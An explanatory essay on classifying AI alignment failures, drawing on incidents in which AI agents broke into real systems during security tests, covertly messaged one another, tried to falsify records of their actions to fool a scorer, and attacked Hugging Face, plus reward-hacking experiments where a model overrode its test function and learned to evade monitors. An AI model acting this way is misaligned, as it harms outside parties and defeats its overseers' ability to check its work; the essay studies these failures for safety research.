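The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the fault was in the training reward, not the written policy. If the combined reward favoured flattering answers, as OpenAI's account suggests, this was a specification failure under the scoring test. It was also one under the feedback test if we judge the ratings against the Model Spec. A thumbs-up may accurately record that someone liked an answer, but OpenAI wanted more than that. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give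 long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

The main cause is less certain. OpenAI has not published the weights or reported retraining the model without the new ratings, and it says only that each change "may have" contributed. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so we can't tell from its success which ones mattered.

Generalization may also have contributed. Users might have rewarded agreeable answers in everyday conversations, where agreeing did no harm, and the model might then have agreed with people who were angry or distressed. OpenAI says it had not fully recognized how often people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. As with InstructGPT's shoplifting answer, the classification depends on how people rated such conversations, if they rated them at all.

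### Security tests connected to the internet

The main suspected cause in the GPT-4o case is the training reward, whereas the incidents at Anthropic began with a fault in the set-up. In 2026 Anthropic identified four incidents in which versions of its model Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information (the flag). The prompts described a fictional scenario and, as Anthropic reported in July, did not prescribe a method.

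All four prompts said the model had no internet access. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The prompts therefore matched what the designers intended but described the environments wrongly. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

The prompts also never specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The same omission in a sealed environment would have mattered little, because the model could have reached only systems built for the exercise.

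Anthropic's July report treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often described the internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic revised that diagnosis in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

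### How the models treated the evidence

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the signs that it was on the real internet, Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

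Anthropic also replayed the incident from the moment when the model settled on its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45%, roughly as often as without the added signs. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. The failure therefore happened only partly because the model didn't know the setting was real.

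The missing limits in the prompt also mattered. In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. So a clearer prompt might have helped at first but lost much of its effect during a long task.

An internal research model checked more carefully where it was. After its assigned target shut down, it ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas another copy that saw them one at a time counted 66%. It later broke into an unrelated system but stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. This may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. But when Anthropic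 allowed it to end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the name closely matched the fictional target's. When given more evidence that the company was real, it still acted against the site in about 67% of replays, compared with about 69% without that evidence. A notice on the site forbidding access lowered the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. Its behaviour depended on whether it had permission, which the original prompt had left unclear.

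In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, as the designers would have wanted, but another fault in the set-up prevented it from ending the task. It tried to give up seven more times and also broke into outside systems.

We cannot blame the accidental connection alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

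### What training may have taught Claude

The models' bias could come from a gap in their training. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects this makes its models too quick to assume they are in one. If so, the case resembles CoinRun, because treating doubtful situations as simulated would usually have been correct in training.

Anthropic found training episodes that fit this explanation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes came from computer tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The surroundings really were simulated, so the model's actions harmed nobody, but the designers did not want it to learn that such actions were acceptable.

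The feedback test depends on whether these episodes earned rewards, and Anthropic has not published this. The behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training, which suggests that the rewards did not favour it on balance. This is weak evidence for a failure of generalization, because a few bad rewards could still have encouraged the behaviour while other training reduced its overall rate.

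Anthropic had also developed training tasks in which an obstacle made success impossible and only accepting failure was rewarded. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and another without them. The second version, which was also trained with a penalty for unnecessary questions, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

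In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and trained it further with a wider set of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more biased, fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The tasks filled a gap in the training situations, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, but they also rewarded stopping, so the result doesn't show whether the original fault lay in the rewards or in the range of situations.

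The scoring test is also hard to apply to Mythos 5's exercise. A document in the exercise said that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a package that nobody had yet registered. Anthropic thinks the intended solution may have been to upload a malicious package under that name. That could have earned full marks in a simulation, but on the real internet it harmed outsiders. To classify the failure, we would have to know whether the training reward covered such harm, or decide that it should have.

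New simulations cannot easily resolve this question. In Anthropic's replica of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. It was right this time because the replica was a simulation, so these runs cannot show how often a model would wrongly reach the same conclusion about a real situation.

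### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had clearer instructions. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a flag as proof. The prompt allowed only that weakness and warned that an agent would fail if it used another method.

Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared software service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on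 an unreleased research model, and the rest on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, but agrees that concern about the scorer kept many agents working after they had the flag.

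They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had calculated, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

The prompt required the intended method, which matched what OpenAI wanted to measure, but the scorer accepted any correct flag. The agents tried to make it look as if they had used the intended method. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

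The choice of tasks was another fault in the set-up. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, which would make those tasks impossible for an agent that followed the prompt.

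Applying the scoring test to the evaluation's own scorer separates two kinds of misbehaviour. Submitting a calculated flag would have earned full marks, so it would have been a specification failure. The attack on Hugging Face earned no marks, so we cannot explain it as a successful exploit of this scorer. But the model had learned its habits in earlier training, so the diagnosis depends more on that training than on the evaluation.

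### Training rewards and generalization in the Hugging Face case

OpenAI's technical report gives direct evidence of bad rewards in that training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing tool, copied the original and received a reward. Another had to set the time of a post on a simulated social media site to a particular value, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent gave itself extra permissions on the machine and changed the time. This was the result the task required, and the reward did not depend on whether the method was acceptable.

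OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings in unauthorized ways more often over the course of one of the relevant training runs. This part of the case is a specification failure by the feedback test, because training rewarded the kind of behaviour that later appeared in the attack.

The unauthorized communication seems to have begun differently. OpenAI trains its agents to share work through an official tool, and it believes they generalized from this to leaving messages for one another in places not meant for communication. Training then reinforced the habit. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents should have kept separate, rose sharply.

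On that account, communication began as a robustness failure and became a specification failure once it earned rewards. As in Tree Gridworld, the classification depends on when we take the training period to have ended. The feedback may have been good up to the first improvised message, but by the July evaluation some of it had plainly been bad.

The agents' willingness to help one another also suggests generalization. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but might give others information about the scorer. Rewarding agents for completing their own tasks gives them little reason to do this, but training them to cooperate might. The evidence is mixed, because the agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that were running out of time or that the recruiters thought could no longer pass. METR reports a researcher's suggestion that training in cooperation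 could explain why the agents readily followed one another's requests, but did not investigate it.

The agents also seem to have learned what scorers usually check. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read the reasoning in which they planned this. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. METR suggests that the agents may therefore have learned not to worry about scorers reading it, though they could also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

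Anthropic tested whether training on flawed rewards could lead to such an attack. In a simplified simulation of the incident, none of the company's eight production models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports a link between reward hacking in training and the break-in, but the tested model came from a different company than the model in the real incident, and the simulated attack was much easier.

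In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure also fell by a factor of more than 100 when they used the system prompt and supporting software of its commercial products. The bad rewards may have been necessary for the attack, but they were not enough to cause it in every setting. Impossible tasks, a shared service and a prompt that did too little to discourage such behaviour also seem to have contributed.

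We can't yet say which cause mattered most. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that METR has called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour. OpenAI's review shows that unwanted behaviour earned rewards and became more common, but the company has not published a retraining test to measure the effect of those rewards.

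In the table, "unsettled" marks results that depend on training details the companies have not published.

| Failure | Right and wrong layers | Scoring test | Feedback test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Written policy right; training reward wrong | Probably a high score: specification failure | Bad by the standard of the Model Spec: specification failure | Probably the mix of rewards; the share due to each change is unsettled |
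| Mythos 5's malicious package | Set-up wrong; prompt inaccurate and without limits | Unsettled: the reward may not have covered harm to outsiders | Unsettled: no published rewards for the reckless training episodes | Unsettled: Anthropic found no single root cause |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a real company | Set-up wrong; prompt unclear about permission | Unsettled | Unsettled | Set-up and prompt both contributed; the role of training is unsettled |
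| Agents' unauthorized communication | Set-up allowed it; training reward later reinforced it | High score in some training cases: specification failure | Possibly good at first, then bad: depends on when training ends | Probably generalization first, then rewards; their shares are unsettled |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Prompt clear about the method; scorer, tasks and some training rewards wrong | No gain from the evaluation's scorer; the training reward's score is unsettled | Partly bad: at least partly a specification failure | Unsettled: OpenAI has not published a retraining test |

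## Does the diagnosis tell engineers which fix to use?

After an incident, engineers have to decide what to change, even if they can't yet say which cause mattered most. The practical case for the distinction is that a specification failure suggests improving the feedback, while a robustness failure suggests more varied training or a different inductive bias. Training on new tracks, for example, would probably not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling, because hitting the targets would still have earned points.

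### When the suggested repair does nothing

Shah points out that this advice can mislead. Correcting a reward doesn't change the trained model if the reward was wrong only in situations that never came up in training. Suppose the company in his pull-request story decides that it was rewarding merge clicks, calls the human farms a specification failure, and rewrites the reward so that clicks from captive programmers get no reward. No programmer was captive during training, so retraining with the new reward would produce the same system.

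The two CoinRun teams with different reward programs face a harder version of this problem. The table shows what each program would teach.

| | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin often somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Program rewards the coin | Agent learns to go right | Agent learns to fetch the coin |
| Program rewards the right-hand end | Agent learns to go right | Agent learns to go right |

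The team that rewards reaching the right-hand end starts in the bottom left cell. Ngo's scoring test classes this as a specification failure, but correcting the program alone moves the team to the top left, where training produces the same agent. The feedback test classes it as a failure of generalization, but moving the coin alone takes the team to the bottom right, where the rewards now favour the wrong goal. The team needs both fixes, but it couldn't learn that from either diagnosis.

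### What each remedy changes

Engineers can do more than improve the reward or add data. Several common fixes for one kind of failure change something that seems to belong to the other kind.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main target | How it crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards | Scores for behaviour that occurs in training | Specification failures | Has no effect unless training includes the relevant situations |
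| Varying the training situations | Where the rewards apply | Robustness failures | Can also make a faulty reward harder to exploit |
| Keeping several hypotheses and deferring when they disagree | What the system does when its training leaves the right action open | Robustness failures | Needs a supervisor who gives correct answers |
| Judging reasoning as well as outputs | Which good outputs earn a reward | Right actions for wrong reasons | Changes the feedback in order to change generalization |
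| Limiting updates | How much the system learns from suspicious rewards | Specification failures | Leaves the faulty reward in place |

Varying the situations works well when engineers know what to vary, as with the moved coin in CoinRun, but they cannot vary everything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, every safe example was also saferous, so the data cannot show which concept the system learned. Engineers can add examples in which that condition fails, but other conditions will still hold in every example.

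Training an AI system in new situations can also do harm if the rewards depend only on outward behaviour. Alex Turner gives an example in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Suppose an AI system cares about people, and its developers test it with a scenario in which someone seems to be dying outside the laboratory. The system goes out to help without permission, and the developers penalize it for leaving. The penalty makes unauthorized exits less likely, but it may also weaken the concern for people that led the system to leave.

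Engineers who design a system to defer to people accept that some gaps will remain. In a 2026 research agenda, the AI safety researcher Benjamin Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. A robot that kept all three hypotheses could notice that they disagree and ask someone before moving. Reward-model ensembles use disagreement in a similar way, though they miss errors that all their members share.

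The robot first has to notice that something has changed, which can be hard. Plaut and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when the coin had moved. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did worse than simply having the agent ask for help after it had worked on a level for a while without solving it. With language-model agents, the researchers instead added an instruction to quit if the agent could not rule out harmful consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

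Judging the reasoning might have helped with GPT-4o-mini, whose training answers were honest but whose reasoning focused on the tests. This fix changes the feedback to affect what the model does later.

Some methods for limiting updates try to confine bad behavior to part of a model instead of preventing the model from learning it. Gradient routing sends the updates associated with hacking to one part of the model, which developers later delete. In an easy test environment in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, this kept hacking near zero. But the method also worked when it sorted updates by the irrelevant contrast between vampires and werewolves, so its success was not evidence that it had identified hacking.

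### Comparing fixes for one loophole

Aria Wong's *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares several of these remedies on the same flaw. Wong trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard programming problems. The model earned 3 points for code that passed the tests and 0.5 for using the right format. Wong told the model in each prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its code. The model could exploit a loophole by defining its own `run_tests()`, which replaced the real one. Wong counted an answer as a hack if it passed only the model's version of the tests.

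Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When the loophole was open and there was no intervention, the model found it in every run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps. After this training, the models hacked on about 79% of the evaluation problems, and they solved another 14% but also replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

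This is a specification failure by any of the tests, and the obvious fix is to close the loophole. Wong asked what developers could do about loopholes they had not found. Most of the interventions used a monitor to flag suspected hacks. A penalty subtracted 3 points from each flagged answer, and screening removed flagged answers so the model would not learn from them.

Wong tried a perfect monitor, which had access to the real tests, and versions of it with 10% or 30% of the verdicts flipped. The two realistic monitors were a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) and a second language model acting as a judge. Wong also tried inoculation prompting. Wong ran each set-up three times.

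| Intervention | Hacking after training | Effect on honest problem-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitor with penalty | About 0% | Better than training without the loophole |
| Perfect monitor with screening | 0.9% | Better than training without the loophole |
| 90% accurate monitor with penalty | 15% on average; one run of three learned to hack | Worse than with a perfect monitor |
| Probe with penalty | 0% | Better than with the judge |
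| Probe with screening | One run of three learned to hack | Better than with the judge |
| Judge with penalty | Reduced, although the judge was only about 50% accurate on hacks during training | Much worse than with the probe |
| Judge with screening | Two runs of three learned to hack | Much worse than with the probe |
| Inoculation prompts | From low to almost complete, depending on the run | Worst with the most protective prompt |

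Perfect screening kept the model from learning from any hack, but some hacking still emerged because the remaining answers included correct solutions that also replaced the tests. These solutions earned full reward. That was good feedback on whether the code worked, but it also taught the model to replace tests more often, which is part of the hack.

The failure of the 90% accurate monitor has a simpler explanation. A hack that the monitor caught earned only the 0.5 points for format, and one that it missed earned 3.5. On average, a hack was therefore worth

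$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than the 0.5 points for an honest wrong answer. When the model could not solve a problem, hacking still paid. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would lower the average to $0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times 3.5 = -0.1$. It would also increase the punishment for honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake, which could make the model a worse programmer.

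Three runs per set-up turned out to be too few to rely on. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten runs and trained for twice as long. This time, the model learned to hack in most runs with a probe or judge penalty. The models learned to get past these monitors, whereas simulated monitors with random errors worked better at similar or lower accuracy. The probe's earlier success is therefore weak evidence of how such a penalty would perform in a long training run.

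### Easier problems instead of better rewards

Wong and colleagues describe reward hacking as a specification failure, but one of their remedies changed only the data. They replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, which raised the share of training problems the model could solve at the start from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, six runs in ten learned to hack, compared with all ten on the harder problems. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems changed the results only slightly.

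A calculation shows how this could work. The training method samples 16 answers to each problem and reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If $k$ of the 16 answers earn full reward and the rest all earn the same lower reward, each successful answer gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{16-k}{k}}.$$

If a hack is the only success, its weight is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If eight honest answers also succeed, then $k = 9$ and the weight falls to about 0.9. The hack receives the same reward as before, but training reinforces it less than a quarter as strongly.

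In a second environment, the model answered medical questions and earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Wong and colleagues changed both the data and the feedback, using easier questions, a more capable judge and a lower threshold for flagging answers. Together, these changes reduced sycophancy by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, and performance did not drop.

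All these experiments used one small model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models generalize hacking across coding problems much less readily than GPT-OSS models do. The remedies might therefore rank differently for another model.

### Forecasting what a reward will teach

A monitor has to recognize a hack when it sees one. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ask instead what an agent would become if it learned from a new experience. Their agent starts with data that contain no hacks. From these it learns a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the next reward, and a value function $Q_\theta$, which estimates all later reward. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method takes three steps:

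1. It trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It lets each copy act for $n$ steps and scores the result with the agent's current estimates:

$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n).$$

3. It discards the experience if the copy that learned from it gets the lower score.

In one small game, the agent is supposed to move a box up, but the full version has a tile that mistakenly gives 5 points. A copy of the agent that learns from the tile keeps returning to it and moves the box down. The current reward model gives this behaviour a low score, so the method discards the experience. The method keeps the experience in another version, where collecting the 5 points does not interfere with moving the box up, so it does not reject every surprise.

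Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid games and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The ordinary agents learned to hack. Agents trained with the new method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. They also prove that if the score is always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, the method never accepts an experience that would make the policy worse by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would improve it by more than $2\epsilon$.

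The method depends heavily on the initial data. In five of the seven tasks, continuing to use the reward model learned from those data was enough, without any forecasting. For the grid games, the researchers had to collect the data in a safe version with the hack removed. One game, in which a bucket makes every tomato look watered, also needed a model of the world that stayed accurate despite the bucket. The robot agents took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

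Forecasting can help where a penalty for straying from a safe policy cannot. In one of the grid games, Opryshko and colleagues found no penalty strength in any of the ten runs that ranked the best policy above both the safe policy and the hack. A penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the best policy.

Their method also worked better when it discarded suspicious experiences than when it punished them. In Wong's first benchmark, by contrast, penalties usually prevented more hacking than screening did. Punishment stopped the temporary copies in their method from learning the hack, so the method could no longer use them to predict where the experience would lead. Whether engineers should punish or discard suspected hacks therefore depends on the training method as well as the kind of failure.

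The method would not have fixed the problem in CoastRunners. The game's targets gave points from the start, so the reward model would learn to reward hitting them and would give circling a high score. Opryshko and colleagues say that designers still need better rewards in such cases. Their method relies on good generalization to contain a specification failure. It protects an agent from a faulty reward only if the reward model has learned something close to the intended goal from earlier data and applies it correctly to new behaviour.

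### Harms that neither repair addresses

Plaut thinks many safety failures come from bad generalization, but lists several that do not. Some problems already appear in training, and developers either miss them because they are rare or see them and leave them unfixed. Privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift. Several agents can cause harm together even if each behaves safely on its own.

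In an invented example of the last kind, a thousand trading agents each follow a sensible rule to sell when prices fall, and together they cause a crash. Engineers could check each agent for a wrong reward or a badly generalized goal and find neither. A better fix would be to limit how fast the agents can trade, which changes the market rather than the agents.

### Keeping the distinction as a plan

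Some researchers who doubt that the distinction can classify failures still use it to organize their work. In an interview that Turner quotes, Paul Christiano says that one generally cannot look at a system and separate its outer alignment from its inner alignment. He uses the terms mainly to describe a two-step plan in which researchers first develop an objective that captures what people want well enough, then build a system that has adopted that objective and pursues nothing else.

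The plan has a clear advantage, because completing both steps would be enough for success and people can study each one separately. A team helping people judge complicated answers, for example, does not need to know how a network will generalize. The strongest objection is that the steps stop being separate once training begins. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, easier problems partly substituted for a better reward. In Turner's example of the dying person, a penalty that accurately enforces a rule might damage the motive the second step is meant to produce.

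### Replacing it with more specific questions

Shah would stop sorting failures into the two kinds, except in clear cases such as CoastRunners and CoinRun. He would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" when planning, because he thinks they mislead people. He suggests talking instead about the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and what the model knows that its overseers do not.

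These questions work well for Wong's loophole. The feedback was bad because the reward program accepted tests that the model had written. The data made the problem worse because most of the tasks were too hard to solve honestly at first. The model could also learn that its own function would replace the real one, and the reward program never checked for this. Each answer suggests a repair, and engineers can make all three without deciding whether the failure is one of specification or robustness.

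But engineers can't work out where to start from a list of questions. Almost any serious failure will involve some bad feedback, some gaps in the data and something the overseers did not know. To choose between repairs, engineers still have to find out which one would have prevented the failure, and that causal question proved very hard to answer for the Hugging Face break-in. Shah's outline of a plan also keeps something close to the old division. Researchers would decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that provides it, and then search for new situations in which the system would still behave badly. He says the last two steps vaguely resemble outer and inner alignment.

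### Rejecting the two-step plan

Turner thinks the plan turns one hard problem into two harder ones. The first is to find an objective that stays correct under any amount of optimization. Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds, so they train it to seek high scores from a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If they succeed, its goal is a high score rather than diamonds. The system then has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and the grader has to withstand that search even though the system may be much more intelligent than the grader's designers.

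The second problem is to make a system care about that objective and nothing else. Turner argues that nobody has ever observed this, even in people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade does it to save his friends, not to activate his brain's reward system, although past rewards helped form his values. By the usual definition, his loyalty is a failure of inner alignment. Turner concludes that the plan sets out to prevent the only process known to have produced human values.

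Turner also argues that a reward need not describe the goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that is not the behavior she ultimately wants. Turner compares the reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. On his view, engineers should ask what each reward will teach the system at that point in its training. He makes an exception for games such as chess, where a program can recognize a win in any position and simply rewarding wins is fine.

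Defenders of the plan could drop the requirement that the system care about its score, and instead try to prove that its behaviour will score well whatever its motives. This avoids deliberately building a system that wants to fool its grader, but it still requires an objective that gives the right answer in every situation the system might bring about. Turner considers meeting that requirement harder than alignment itself.

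The more serious difficulty for Turner is that his alternative requires engineers to predict what a reward will teach. He concedes that a precise theory will probably not arrive in time, though he expects rough predictions to be useful. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that researchers still rely on heuristics and have repeatedly been surprised by how models generalize. Turner did foresee that correct labels could produce bad behaviour, but the same honest answers increased hacking in GPT-4o-mini and reduced it in GPT-4.1. An engineer choosing a reward would need to know which result to expect.

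## Does the diagnosis decide who is responsible?

If engineers can't reliably predict what a reward will teach, it may seem unfair to blame them for what a system learns. On this view, a specification failure is the fault of whoever wrote the objective, while a robustness failure is nobody's fault. The textbook cases appear to support this. Somebody at OpenAI chose the game score as the boat's reward, and the choice was a mistake. In CoinRun the reward was correct, so nobody seems to have done anything wrong when the agent ran past the coin.

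But in both cases, the researchers made a choice and were surprised by the result. OpenAI's researchers did not expect the boat to circle, and the researchers who trained the CoinRun agent chose its levels as well as its reward.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We usually hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could have known what it would do and had enough control to prevent it. If a machine keeps changing its own rules as it learns, its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to step in. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

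A common reply is that people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the exact act. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but still ought to keep it on a lead. Developers who know that many policies fit their training data can expect some of those policies to behave badly outside that data. This reply is weak if developers know only that something might go wrong, because that doesn't tell them what to do. It is much stronger if they know of a particular gap and an easy way to fill it, such as moving the coin in 2% of the levels.

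The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should see people and automated systems as collaborators, with the people in charge. The people choose the system's tasks, supervise it, and can stop or change it, so they are responsible in roughly the way a manager is. This view is harder to apply when a system acts too fast for anyone to supervise, although someone still decided to run it.

Responsibility also takes several forms. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people often want to punish whoever deserves it, but that when a robot causes harm, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished blame from the duty to explain one's actions, the public accountability of officials and the duty to prevent harm. A company can owe compensation for an accident, or an explanation of it, without deserving blame. The law can therefore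 close part of Matthias's responsibility gap without settling whether anyone deserves blame.

### Deciding in advance who covers what

Leong advises settling first what the reward should cover and what training should handle, which amounts to dividing up work. Suppose one team at a company writes the reward and another chooses the training method and data. If the company expects the reward team to rule out kidnapping and the system kidnaps people, the reward team left something out. If it expects the training team to produce a system that avoids kidnapping without being told, the same behaviour is the training team's failure.

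The diagnosis depends on how the company divided the work, so the company can't use it to determine how it should have divided the work. After an accident, each team has an incentive to describe its own job narrowly. Writing down the division beforehand prevents some disputes about who was supposed to do what, but it doesn't show that the division was sensible. There may have been no team that agreed to cover the case that went wrong. People outside the company never agreed to the division, so it gives them no reason to accept that they are owed nothing.

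### Wrong requirements and failure to meet them

Engineers have long distinguished between asking for the wrong thing and failing to build what was asked for. They use validation to check whether the requirements match what people need, and verification to check whether the product meets those requirements. In a conventional software project, each requirement leads to part of the design and then to particular lines of code, so investigators can often trace a mistake to the stage where it entered and the people who worked on that stage.

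*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary. A failure is a departure from what a system's designers specified or what people implicitly expected. Its cause is a fault, which may be a broken component or a mistake in the design. The definition of failure covers both kinds of fault, so engineers can agree that a system failed before they agree on why.

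Even in conventional engineering, specification and robustness failures do not account for every accident. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail because components interact in unexpected ways, although each one meets its own requirements. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the flight-control software worked as designed but pushed the planes' noses down because a single sensor gave faulty readings. They say such failures often happen because people define the system too narrowly and overlook the organizations and people around the machine.

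Faults are harder to trace in learned systems. The CoinRun agent has no line of code for "fetch the coin" that someone could compare with the requirement, and the requirement is partly in the training levels. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers currently cannot understand learned systems well enough to rule out faults, and that testing cannot make up for this when the stakes are high.

A calculation shows why. If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of independent trials, the chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

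$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

trials without a failure. For the rate of one failure in a billion that Bloomfield and Rushby give for critical systems, that means about three billion trials. The result would also apply only to situations like those in the trials, so a distribution shift could make it worthless.

They recommend surrounding the learned part with simpler, conventional components that check its behaviour and step in if necessary. If nobody can show that a model is safe on its own, running it without these components is a choice that someone can be held responsible for, whether the failure came from the model's reward or its generalization.

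### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American product liability law contains a distinction that looks similar. Section 2 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts draw on, recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
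- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and it is not reasonably safe without that alternative.
- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and it is not reasonably safe without them.

A wrong objective resembles a design defect, because the product works as designed but the design is bad. A failure to learn the right objective resembles a manufacturing defect, because the product departs from its intended design. If courts accepted this comparison, it would reverse the intuition about blame. The maker would be liable for a specification failure only if the risk was foreseeable and a better design was available, but would be liable for a robustness failure even after taking every precaution.

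Courts may well reject the comparison with manufacturing defects. A typical manufacturing defect is a crack in one bottle that the others from the factory don't have, whereas every copy of a trained model contains the same numbers. One could also define the design as the reward, the data and the training method. The CoinRun agent would then have a design defect if moving the coin during training was a reasonable alternative. But if two models trained from the same design differ only because of the random seed, the worse one might resemble the cracked bottle.

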